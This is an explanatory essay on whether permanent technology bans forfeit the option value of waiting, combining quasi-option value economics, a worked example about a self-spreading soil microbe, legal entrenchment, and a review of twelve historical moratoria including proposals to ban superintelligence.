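# Permanent technology bans and the option value of waiting

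## The question and the terms it needs

A technology ban is a legal rule that forbids developing, testing or using a particular technology. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has forbidden its parties to explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere since 1963, and many countries outlaw human cloning. Other bans are mainly proposals. Some campaigners want to prohibit solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, and others want to prohibit superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The case for such a ban normally rests on the harm the technology might do, and often also on an argument about timing.

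The argument for waiting is that nobody can undo the release of certain technologies, but a society that waits can still release them later. By then it will also know more about the dangers and how to contain them. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth something even to a person who expects the technology to turn out well. Postponing an irreversible act has extra value because the later decision can use new information, and economists call this quasi-option value. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the same idea to regulators, arguing that when a harm is irreversible and they lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the price of that option as a premium for freezing the status quo and staying flexible while new information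 comes in.

A permanent ban seems to fit this argument badly, because waiting was attractive only in that it could end. Suppose that people in 2080 have worked out how to make the technology safe but have no means of lifting the ban. The ban has then taken from them the choice that their grandparents waited to preserve. It rules out using the technology, just as release would have ruled out going without it. Defenders of the ban may still argue that the technology is too dangerous for anyone ever to have, but if this objection is sound, they cannot appeal to the value of deciding later. Sunstein attaches a warning to his own rule that irreversible harms sometimes lie on all sides of a problem.

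The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a current version of the charge in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). One of the ways he says a pause in AI development could go wrong is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks the risk is greater under a tightly enforced global agreement, because the work could not continue in any country. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration even though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Whether the charge applies to them depends on what "permanent" means, and people who argue about bans use the word loosely.

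### Release, moratoria and bans

Release here means making a technology available in a way that nobody can afterwards recall, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. Approving a medicine does not count as release, because the regulator can pull it from pharmacies a year later, even if some patients have come to harm in the meantime. Whether an AI model has been released depends on what the developer hands over. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, anyone can download them, change them and run them on their own computers, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nobody can recall them. A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can still switch the model off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives much the same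 description and adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards fairly easily.

The vocabulary of restraint is in worse order. Two legal scholars at UCLA, Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, reviewed twelve historical moratoria and found the existing literature thin and confused about what the word covers. They define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity. It lies between consent and prohibition, and afterwards the activity may stay forbidden, resume, or resume under limits. The term comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could grant a deferment of payment. (A debtor with a deferment still owes the money.)

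Herzog and Parson say that anyone who drafts a moratorium has three basic things to settle. The scope is the range of activities it covers. The actors are those who adopt it and those it binds. These may be the same, as when scientists agree among themselves to hold off, or different, as when a government restrains firms. The termination conditions determine when it ends. They can be a duration ("after 10 years"), an outside event such as a rise of more than 2.5 degrees in average global temperature, a decision procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or some mixture. Herzog and Parson treat any further duties in the text, such as a duty to do research, as separate from the moratorium itself, so a moratorium can meet their definition without producing any knowledge.

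A provisional measure can also last for decades. In 1948 Chile proposed freezing the dispute over territory in Antarctica for five to ten years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 instead left existing claims as they stood and barred new or enlarged ones for as long as the treaty is in force. Herzog and Parson count this as a moratorium, and it has held for more than sixty years.

A conditional prohibition is a moratorium with no end date that lasts until stated conditions hold. A permanent ban is a prohibition with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. "Permanent" describes the ban's text, not how long it will last, so an ordinary statute can be a permanent ban even if the next parliament could easily repeal it. An irrevocable ban is a permanent ban that nobody can ever lift. Successors are the people who will later hold authority over the ban.

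To see how the forms of restraint differ, suppose that a laboratory has engineered a soil microbe that supplies nitrogen to wheat and maize, so that farmers could do without most of their artificial fertiliser. The microbe spreads from field to field by itself. It may be beneficial, or it may slowly ruin the soil for everything else, and nobody can yet tell which. Every form of restraint could open with the same clause: "No person in a signatory state may place the nitrogen microbe in open soil." That clause settles the scope and the actors, and the forms differ in the sentence that follows it.

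| Form of restraint | The sentence that comes next |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | None; the text stops there |
| Irrevocable ban | "No authority, present or future, may amend or repeal this clause." |
| Moratorium with an end date | "This clause lapses on 1 January 2037." |
| Moratorium with a procedure | "This clause lapses when a majority of the signatories so votes at an annual meeting." |
| Conditional prohibition | "This clause lapses when an independent panel certifies a method that kills the microbe in open soil within one season." |
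| Entrenched permanent ban | "Only nine tenths of the signatories, voting together, may repeal this clause." |

The wording in the second row would not by itself make a ban irrevocable, since a later government might ignore it. The opening clause matters as much as the sentence after it. As written, it lets laboratories study the microbe, whereas a clause against "culturing" it would shut them down. Herzog and Parson found the same variation in scope among eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering. Some would stop only large operations, the strictest would suspend even the smallest field experiment, and a few are vague enough to cover computer modelling.

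The last row is a case of entrenchment, assuming that a bare majority of the signatories adopted the ban. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than it was to adopt. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), separate such laws into two provisions. In their example, one provision bans bicycles from a park and the other protects that ban against later legislators. Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarises a slightly different test from the constitutional lawyer Nick Barber, which is whether a rule is harder to change than it would be under an institution's default procedure. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ on a constitutional clause that takes a two-thirds vote both to adopt and to repeal, which only Barber's test would count as entrenched. Drafters can also entrench a moratorium to prevent anyone from ending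 it early.

It can be hard to tell whether a real proposal is a conditional prohibition or a permanent ban. In SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025), a guide to proposed rules for solar geoengineering, Josh Horton points out that a moratorium's conditions can be so onerous or so vague that nobody could ever meet them, which makes it effectively a ban. He thinks this happened with germ-line gene therapy, the alteration of human DNA in ways that children inherit. A group of academics proposed the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering in 2022. Its proponents say that its duration would stay open to political debate, but they set out no way of lifting it, so Horton classes it as a ban too. He is right on the text alone, but the text does not settle whether the signatories could drop the agreement later.

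### Three ways to lose a choice

A ban that "closes the choice" does something irreversible, but "irreversible" can also describe the costs of delay. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows one way. If parliaments allow the nitrogen microbe after thirty years, nobody gets back the thirty harvests. Bostrom makes a similar point about superintelligence, which he thinks could cure disease and ageing, since about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits. These costs may be enormous, and a later decision to allow the technology can't help those who have already died. Delay still differs from losing the choice, because in year thirty somebody can still decide.

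An option can be lost physically. Once a microbe has spread through the soil of a whole continent, even a unanimous vote of the world's governments could not recall it. Restraint can also cause a physical loss, if people forget how to make the technology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to argue that much of the necessary skill is held by people and cannot be preserved in equations or diagrams. If design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented, and making them again would partly require reinventing them.

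Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, places such forgetting on a spectrum. At one end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components. Towards the other, it gives up all its weapons and the means of producing them, and perhaps its civil reactors as well. He finds no point on the spectrum that guarantees a state could not rearm, since a determined one could probably do so given enough time and resources. He concedes that this is informed speculation, because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed. But if he is right about nuclear weapons, successors could recover the skill that a ban destroys with enough time and resources, whereas they could not remove the microbe from the soil. Ritchie also distinguishes a state's capacity to reverse course from its intent to do so, and a ban could erode either without affecting the other.

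In law, a choice is lost completely only when nobody has the authority to lift the ban, even by a unanimous vote. Short of that, how open the choice remains depends on the votes needed for repeal. A ban that a simple majority can repeal leaves the choice open, one that requires nine-tenths makes repeal harder, and one that requires unanimity lets any single signatory block it.

In the political case, someone has the authority to lift the ban but nobody ever uses it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that lawyers have focused almost entirely on formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules, and have neglected the many other ways politicians make their policies last. Matthew Barnett gives two examples from nuclear power in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government declared a moratorium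 that it meant to last three months, which became part of a plan to give up nuclear power entirely. In the United States, the law permits new nuclear plants, but capacity has been almost flat since 1990, in part, Barnett thinks, because regulators can keep tightening their requirements without limit.

Bostrom suggests how one postponement might lead to another. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the date arrives, they think "not today". This can happen even if everyone is rational. If the people with influence over the decision are always young and healthy enough to gain by waiting, each new cohort will have a good reason to delay. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over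 timing.

Political loss is the hardest of the three to recognise from outside. A ban may have lasted a century because the people under it could not repeal it, or because they reconsidered it every few years and each time decided to keep it.

### What a judge of a ban has to settle

The case against permanent bans involves smaller questions, and the answer to one often changes what is at stake in the next. The proposal to prohibit superintelligence raises all of them.

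1. What is the chance to decide later worth, and how much of that worth would be left after release, or under a ban?
2. Can anybody lift the ban? This takes in the legal authority, the politics of using it, and whether anyone would still be able to build the technology.
3. Does anyone learn anything while the ban holds? The argument for waiting assumes that knowledge improves, and a ban that reaches into the laboratories may stop it from improving.
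4. May one generation bind the next at all? The dead-hand objection is the complaint that people now dead should not govern the living through rules the living cannot readily change.
5. Would successors use the power to lift the ban well? They might keep out a technology that is worth having, and they might also let in a disastrous one.
6. On what terms, then, should the ban end: at a date, on a condition, by a vote, or never?

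## How to value waiting, and what release and a ban leave of it

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an official estimates a project's benefits, subtracts its costs, and approves the project if the difference (the net present value) is positive. Two 1974 papers showed that this rule goes wrong when a project cannot be undone and more information is coming. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) made the argument about developing wild land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) made it about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

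Suppose the nitrogen microbe is worth 100 to society if it is harmless and −300 if it ruins the soil, and today's best estimate is a 0.6 chance that it is harmless. Releasing it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. An irrevocable ban is worth 0, because the microbe is never released. Now suppose governments wait until scientists know for certain whether it is harmless. There is a 0.6 chance that they learn it is, release it and gain 100, and a 0.4 chance that they learn it would ruin the soil, keep it in the laboratory and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.

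The governments gain that 60 only because they can fit the decision to what they learn while they wait. If they waited and learned nothing, they would face the same losing bet, turn it down and end up with 0. The 60 is the quasi-option value, the value of learning given that the choice is still open.

### The model behind the number

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, set out the original argument in a simple model with one tract of wild land and two periods. In the first period, a planner either preserves the tract or develops it, and development is irreversible. The planner knows the first period's benefits but not the second's, which depend on an unknown quantity, θ, such as the usefulness of a plant that grows there. Fisher and Krutilla mention a wild relative of maize that botanists had found in a Mexican mountain area slated for development.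 The plant is a perennial, and they estimated that a successful cross with farmed maize could save American growers about $4 billion a year in ploughing and seed, though they called the figure highly conjectural.

If the planner will learn nothing about θ between the periods, preserving the tract now is worth

B₁(preserve) + max{ E[B₂(preserve, θ)], E[B₂(develop, θ)] }

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, E takes the average over everything θ might turn out to be, and max picks the larger of two amounts. If the planner will know θ before the second period begins, preserving is worth

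B₁(preserve) + E[ max{ B₂(preserve, θ), B₂(develop, θ) } ]

In the first line, the planner averages over θ and then chooses, while in the second, the planner chooses separately for each value of θ and then averages. By Jensen's inequality, the second amount is never smaller than the first. The difference between them is the quasi-option value. For the microbe, averaging first gives 0, the better of −60 and 0, and choosing first gives 60, the probability-weighted average of 100 and 0.

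Developing the tract at once is worth the same whether or not the planner accounts for the coming information, because it leaves no later decision for that information to improve. A planner who overlooks the information therefore values development correctly but undervalues preservation. Arrow and Fisher described the remedy as a subsidy for preserving the land, equal to the quasi-option value, which would lead this planner to decide correctly.

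The asymmetry between preserving and developing depends on the assumption that protective laws can be repealed. Fisher and Krutilla illustrate the asymmetry with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, whose hot water could drive power stations. Tapping it would eventually end the eruptions of Old Faithful, and no engineering could restore them. The law that protects the park is a serious commitment, but Congress could repeal it if necessary, and the hot water would still be there. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, make the same point about pollution. A country that controls a pollutant can resume polluting if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it waits and the lake dies, acting later cannot save it. An irrevocable ban on geothermal power at Yellowstone would save the geysers, but it would lack the option value that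 economists attach to saving them, because nobody could lift it.

Fisher and Hanemann's formula defines the correction that a careless analysis needs as the value of later knowledge if the authority acts to protect now, minus its value if the authority does not. After the microbe is released, later knowledge is worth nothing, since nobody can act on it. Under a ban that well-informed successors will lift if the microbe proves harmless, later knowledge is worth 60, so the correction in favour of that ban is 60 − 0. Under an irrevocable ban, later knowledge is also worth nothing, so the correction is 0 − 0, and the argument from learning gives no reason to prefer the ban to release.

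### What release and an irrevocable ban each lose

Release and an irrevocable ban both forfeit the quasi-option value, but one can still be worse than the other. The table shows different chances that the microbe is harmless, with the stakes fixed at 100 and 300.

| Chance that it is harmless | Release now | Irrevocable ban | Wait for full information | Lost by releasing | Lost by banning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
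| 0.6 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 90 |

The last two columns show how much releasing and banning each lose compared with waiting. Releasing loses 300 times the chance of disaster, which is the expected harm that waiting would have avoided. Banning loses 100 times the chance that the microbe is harmless, which is the expected benefit that waiting would have secured. The quasi-option value is the smaller of the two losses, which is 60 in the first row, 75 in the second and 30 in the third. Both acts lose at least that much, and the worse act also loses the difference in value between releasing and banning. That difference is 60 in both the first row, where releasing is worse, and the third, where banning is worse.

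An irrevocable ban does destroy the choice as surely as release does, but that doesn't settle which of the two is better. Someone who must pick one of them should pick the ban at a 0.6 chance and release at a 0.9 chance. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives the right answer here, because both acts lose the quasi-option value. The quasi-option value supports a third course, holding off in a way that somebody can end.

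The value of waiting is also largest when the chance that the technology is harmless is 0.75, where release and the ban are equally good. A person who is nearly sure that a technology is harmless or ruinous gains little from further study. The break-even chance depends on the stakes. If the disaster would cause a loss of 9,900 instead of 300, release beats an irrevocable ban only when the chance that the technology is harmless exceeds 0.99.

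### Two option values and the cost of delay

Economists use "option value" for more than one quantity, and the confusion matters to anyone judging a ban. Traeger separates the quantities by comparing three kinds of decision-maker in *What's the Option?* (2013), a working paper later published in a journal as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). The first believes that the choice is now or never. The second knows that the project can go ahead later but expects to learn nothing in the meantime. The third expects to learn. For a project not undertaken today, the quasi-option value is how much more the project is worth to the third decision-maker than to the second. Traeger calls the difference between the second and the first the simple option value, which is what being able to act later is worth to someone who will know no more than today.

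An irrevocable ban puts society in the position of the first decision-maker, with "never" as the answer, so it forfeits both the simple option value and the quasi-option value. At a 0.6 chance, the simple option value is 0, because without new information the microbe would still not be worth releasing later. At 0.9, it is 60, because even an uninformed successor would be right to release the microbe. The quasi-option value adds 30, which gives the 90 that the table shows the ban losing. A critic who counts only the lost learning will therefore understate what a ban forfeits whenever the technology already looks worth releasing.

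Under Traeger's rule, a project should go ahead at once only if its net present value exceeds the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value. In the table, waiting is always the better choice because delay carries no penalty. If waiting instead shrinks every later benefit and cost by a fifth, then at a 0.9 chance waiting is worth 72 (a simple option value of 48 plus a quasi-option value of 24), while release now is still worth 60. A planner who overlooks learning would compare 60 with 48 and release the microbe, a mistake that Arrow and Fisher's subsidy of 24 would correct.

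Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) spread a similar idea from finance, define option value differently, as the gain from being able to act now or later, with learning, over having to act now or never. Here it is 72 − 60, or 12. The quasi-option value is twice as large because it does not subtract what the planner gives up by not releasing at once. Traeger describes the quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on postponing, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of postponing when one will learn. He finds the Dixit-Pindyck value easier to use for simply deciding whether to wait, since any positive figure means the planner should wait. The quasi-option value is more useful for seeing where the gain comes from.

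If waiting halves every payoff, waiting is worth 45 and releasing now is worth 60, so the planner should release. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then 0, but the quasi-option value is 15, because a planner who did wait would gain that much by learning. Michael Hanemann drew a related distinction in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), between quasi-option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the latter is 0, because the planner will act before the information arrives. Waiting can therefore have quasi-option value even when nobody should wait.

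The objection that delay wastes value is stronger when a good outcome is more likely. At a 0.9 chance of a good outcome, waiting beats release only until delay has used up a third of its value, which takes about ten years at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. A thirty-year moratorium would leave waiting worth 27, against 60 for release, so a person who trusts the 0.9 should oppose it. At a 0.6 chance, the same moratorium would reduce the value of waiting from 60 to 18, but that is still better than a ban, worth 0, or release, worth −60.

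A discount rate is a crude way to count these losses. It treats a benefit in thirty years as a smaller benefit to the same society, without accounting for who will be alive to receive it. Bostrom's complaint about the people who die while the world waits is partly that no single percentage can account for them. Anyone who agrees with him can assume a greater loss from delay in the example, which shortens the wait that can be justified.

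By the same arithmetic, a ban that governments can lift only slowly can also lose most of the option. Fisher and Hanemann suggest treating irreversible damage as an extreme lag, in which recovery takes longer than anyone plans for. A legal lag works in the same way. If scientists established that the microbe was harmless but the signatories then needed forty years to agree on repeal, the 60 would shrink to about 12 at a 4 per cent discount rate.

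### When the irreversibility effect fails

Henry's result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that a rational person who expects more information will take a less irreversible position today. People seem to behave this way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information their subjects could expect and found strong support for the effect. But the effect is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions.

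Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a sufficient condition for the effect but left open what happens when a problem does not meet it. The effect can fail mainly when the planner chooses how much to develop, rather than only whether to develop. Fisher and Krutilla assumed that benefits change linearly with the amount of land developed, so the planner's best choice is always to develop all of it or none. They report Hanemann's finding that the effect does not hold in general if the planner can develop any fraction of the tract. It does hold in special cases, such as when the land divides into separate plots and the value of each does not depend on what happens to the others.

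In reply to the worry that the irreversibility effect is fragile, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that Epstein's condition covers more problems than earlier work had indicated. But in an earlier version of the paper, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, they show that the effect clearly fails in one case, when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, meaning that people strongly dislike their living standards going up and down over time. Intuitively, the prospect of information makes the future look better on average, and people who want steady living standards will take some of that gain early, which can mean more irreversible development today.

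These failures matter less for a ban on a self-spreading microbe than for, say, a limit on carbon emissions, because a government can adjust the limit slightly but cannot release the microbe by degrees. Comparing 60 with −60 and 0 therefore requires no theorem about partial release. The objection is stronger for technologies that can be adopted by degrees. A government might license ten nuclear reactors instead of a hundred, and it cannot determine which number is right from the prospect of better information alone.

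The case for waiting can also fail when learning comes from the activity itself. Fisher and Krutilla assume that the planner learns about a wild plant by studying it, which if anything requires leaving its habitat alone. They concede that if the only way to learn is to develop some of the land, doing so may be the best choice, even though it may prove an irreversible mistake. They doubt that this helps where harm shows up late. The gases in old refrigerators escaped mostly after people had scrapped the machines, and the skin cancers caused by a thinner ozone layer took longer still, so by the time anyone could see the results of the experiment, it was out of control. A trial release of the microbe would have the same problem, but research in a sealed laboratory might avoid it, provided that the ban allows such research.

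Both conditions depend on whether the later decision will be better than the present one. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no reason to delay if one will only face "the same or worse decision with the same or worse info". In the example, a ban that produced no knowledge would be worth 0 at a 0.6 chance, the same as an irrevocable ban.

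### When the precaution is irreversible too

Arrow, Fisher and Henry treated development as the irreversible act. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, pointed out that environmental policies also have irreversible costs. A power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys cannot get its money back if sulphur turns out to do little harm. That risk is a reason to postpone the policy, while the risk of permanent damage is a reason to adopt it sooner.

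Pindyck's example concerns a pollutant that enters the environment at 300,000 tons a year and decays at 2 per cent a year. Each ton now does $20 of harm annually. In ten years that figure will settle at either $10 or $30, with equal probability. A government can permanently end the emissions by spending an unrecoverable $2 billion. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the expected benefit of acting now is $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a government that waits ten years can save the $2 billion if the harm settles at $10. Pindyck puts the advantage of waiting at $1.330 billion and the advantage of acting at once at $1.243 billion, so the government does slightly better to wait. If the pollutant decays at only 1 per cent a year, the damage is harder to undo and the advantage of acting at once rises to $1.492 billion, so the government does better to act immediately.

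He then lets the government reverse the policy after ten years and recover part of what it spent. If it could recover less than 62.5 per cent, it would never reverse the policy, even if it learned that the harm was low, because the pollution would return and the savings would be too small. If it could recover 90 per cent, it should act immediately. Being able to lift a policy therefore makes it easier to justify adopting one early. This is relevant to campaigners for a ban, who often treat a repeal clause as a concession to their opponents.

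A ban on a technology can carry sunk costs of this kind. Firms close laboratories, specialists retrain, and states build an inspectorate. Politicians put effort into a treaty instead of other work, and Pindyck mentions "sunk costs of a political nature", which make policies hard to adopt and hard to change afterwards. A ban with large sunk costs might stay in place after good news for the same reason as his policy with a low recovery rate. If restarting the work would cost more than the technology is worth, nobody will want to lift the ban, even if the law makes it easy.

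Losing the option to use a technology is separate from the sunk cost of banning it. Suppose that setting up the ban on the microbe has an unrecoverable cost of 20. At a 0.6 chance, a ban that well-informed successors can lift is worth 60 − 20, or 40, and an irrevocable ban is worth −20. The sunk cost reduces both values by 20. The irrevocable ban loses another 60 because nobody can act on good news. That second loss depends on how much the technology would have been worth, and it can be large even if the ban was free to adopt. In Pindyck's basic model, the two losses occur together because he assumes that nobody can reverse the policy, though he concedes that complete irreversibility may be an extreme assumption. Anyone assessing a real ban should estimate the two losses separately.

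The microbe also differs from the pollution in Pindyck's model, which does its damage gradually while a government waits. Any laboratory that releases the microbe before the government decides can make the decision for everyone, so waiting to see whether it is safe will usually require some prohibition. A reversible prohibition is therefore a way of waiting. Pindyck's argument for postponing costly policies counts against prohibitions that are expensive to undo, and much less against cheap temporary ones.

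Sunstein finds irreversible harms on all sides of some problems, and the precaution itself can be one of them. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he mentions an Alaskan drilling project delayed by five years. The oil stays in the ground, and discounting already accounts for the delay. But an irrevocable ban on drilling would be irreversible in the sense that matters to option value.

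Sunstein also separates option value from a second idea that people express with the word "irreversible". Many people see some losses, such as the extinction of a species, as different in kind from losses of money, and they may call such a loss irreversible when they mean that nothing could make up for it. Sunstein does not think that this makes the loss infinitely large or dictates any particular policy. It does affect how far anyone should trust the example, because the figure of −300 puts ruined soil on the same scale as cheaper fertiliser, and a person can understand the arithmetic and still reject that scale. But this objection does not automatically support a ban, since people may see a cure that no one ever finds, or a way of life that a ban prevents, as a loss of the same kind.

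### Successors who may err

All these calculations assume that later decision-makers have perfect information and good judgement. Under that assumption, the value of waiting does not depend on how bad the disaster would be. Waiting at a 0.6 chance is worth 60 whether ruined soil is a loss of 300 or 3,000, because the later decision-makers never release a harmful microbe. Pindyck finds something similar and calls it a "good news principle": the value of waiting depends on the outcome in which one would have regretted the policy, not on the size of the bad outcome.

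Real successors may keep a ban on a harmless technology or lift one on a disastrous technology, through weak evidence, pressure or plain mistakes. Let g be the chance of rightful lifting, which means that successors lift the ban if the technology is in fact worth having. Let b be the chance of wrongful lifting, which means that they lift it if the technology is in fact disastrous. At a 0.6 chance that the microbe is harmless, a ban that successors can lift is worth

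60g − 120b

The first term is 0.6 × 100 × g. Society gains the 100 only if the microbe is harmless, which has a probability of 0.6, and successors then lift the ban, which has a probability of g. The second term is 0.4 × 300 × b, because society loses the 300 only if the microbe is harmful, which has a probability of 0.4, and successors release it anyway, which has a probability of b. If they leave the ban in place, the value is 0. The formula leaves out the cost of delay and the sunk costs of the ban, but a judge can subtract both.

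The next table applies it to several kinds of successor. The last column uses a 0.9 chance that the microbe is harmless, which by the same reasoning gives 90g − 30b.

| Successors | g | b | Value at 0.6 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Never lift the ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lift the ban | 1 | 1 | −60 | 60 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −30 | 30 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18 | 42 |
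| Eager | 0.8 | 0.5 | −12 | 57 |

A ban is irrevocable in practice if successors never lift it, and it only postpones the release if they always do. At a 0.6 chance, a ban that successors can lift is better than an irrevocable one only if g is more than twice b. The eager successors fail that test, so society would do better if they had no say, even though they would allow a harmless microbe four times out of five.

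Traeger proves that quasi-option value is never negative. The negative entries do not contradict him, because his proof concerns a decision-maker who always takes the best course available at the time, and an extra option cannot harm such a person. But if the option passes to other people who judge badly enough, leaving it to them is worse than leaving them no option. A defender of an irrevocable ban can therefore accept the theory of option value and still reject a repeal clause by arguing that b is too high.

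The strength of that defence depends on the stakes and on today's beliefs. At a 0.9 chance, a ban that can be lifted beats an irrevocable one whenever b is less than three times g, and even successors who decide by coin toss add 30. If the disaster would mean a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the value at a 0.6 chance becomes 60g − 1,200b, so a ban that can be lifted is better only if g is more than twenty times b. People who expect a technology to be ruinous on that scale have a consistent reason to want an irrevocable ban.

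Critics of permanent bans usually talk about g and defenders about b, but a ban's wording doesn't determine either number. Even if a simple majority can repeal the ban, it may never do so. In that case g is near zero, and what scientists learn in the meantime has almost no value for the decision.

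## How to tell whether a ban can be lifted

The text of a ban can be a poor guide to whether it will be lifted. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 ended in a complete phase-out. In 2003, Belgium's parliament passed a law that set closing dates for all seven of the country's reactors and prohibited new ones, but it repealed that law by a large majority in 2025.

An expiry date is no better guide to whether a ban can be lifted. Since the mid-1990s, the US Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. The bar is part of an annual spending bill, so it expires every year unless Congress renews it. Herzog and Parson reported in 2016 that Congress had renewed it every year for two decades, by which time it had lasted about as long as Belgium's open-ended ban.

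To estimate g, the chance that successors will lift a ban on a technology worth having, a judge has to find out who can change the ban and what they would gain by changing it. Past bans are the obvious place to start.

### How twelve moratoria ended

Herzog and Parson sort the twelve moratoria they study by purpose. A risk-management moratorium buys time to assess a danger and work out how to control it. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong whatever its risks and would have preferred a full ban. In a bargaining moratorium, negotiating parties agree not to do something tempting, such as seizing the disputed resource, until they reach a deal. Several cases mix these purposes.

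| Moratorium | Type | Outcome by April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Risk management | Lifted in 1975, with safety rules |
| Engineered flu viruses (2012) | Risk management | Lifted in 2013; a new US funding pause began in 2014 |
| US funding of embryo and fetal research (1974) | Principled conflict | Lifted in 1975 and 1993, reimposed each time, then renewed every year |
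| Antarctic territorial claims (1959) | Bargaining | In force |
| Nuclear weapons tests (1958) | Bargaining | Lapsed in 1961; partly made permanent in 1963; most nuclear states have kept new moratoria since the 1990s |
| Drilling along the US-Mexican sea border (2000) | Bargaining | Renewed, then lifted by 2014 |
| Certain intellectual property complaints at the World Trade Organization (1994) | Bargaining | Renewed repeatedly |
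| Antarctic mining (1976) | Mixed | Replaced in 1991 by a fifty-year moratorium |
| Dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea (1983) | Mixed | Renewed in 1985, made permanent in 1993 |
| Commercial whaling (1982) | Mixed | In force, though some states still hunt |
| Human cloning (1997) | Mixed | US funding moratorium in force; some states and countries passed bans |
| New genetically modified crops in the EU (1999) | Mixed | Lifted in 2004; nine member states still block planting |

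By that date, four of the twelve had ended, one had hardened into a permanent ban, and seven were still in force in some form. (The US government has since ended its pause on virus research as well.)

Whether a ban can be lifted seems to depend most on whether people oppose the activity on principle. Herzog and Parson find such opposition in five of their twelve cases: embryo research, waste dumping, whaling, cloning and Antarctic mining. None of those five moratoria had ended for good, and one of them is the only moratorium that became permanent. A study can reassure people who worry about a risk, but it gives people who think the activity is wrong no reason to relent. All four moratoria that ended are among the other seven. The remaining three are bargains that all or most of the parties found convenient to keep.

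Four in twelve should not be read as a rate, because of how Herzog and Parson chose their cases. They included moratoria that took effect since about the middle of the twentieth century, caused significant debate, and were covered in enough detail by other scholars. A moratorium that ended quietly after six months would probably fail the last two tests. They also required that at least some supporters had intended the suspension to be provisional, which excludes bans that all their makers meant to be permanent. All five of the scientific cases are biomedical. Herzog and Parson also drew up their three types from these same twelve cases, so the match between type and outcome has yet to be tested on other cases.

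### Recombinant DNA and whales

In 1972, biologists published the first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers soon worried that an altered organism might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a committee of a dozen eminent scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but all of them complied.

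Seven months later, scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank to safety measures, many borrowed from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs. They then lifted the moratorium, over strong objections from a minority. Experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and those using more than ten litres of culture stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and began revising them within months, as evidence mounted that the risks were lower than estimated. By Herzog and Parson's account, millions of later experiments have produced no hazardous incident.

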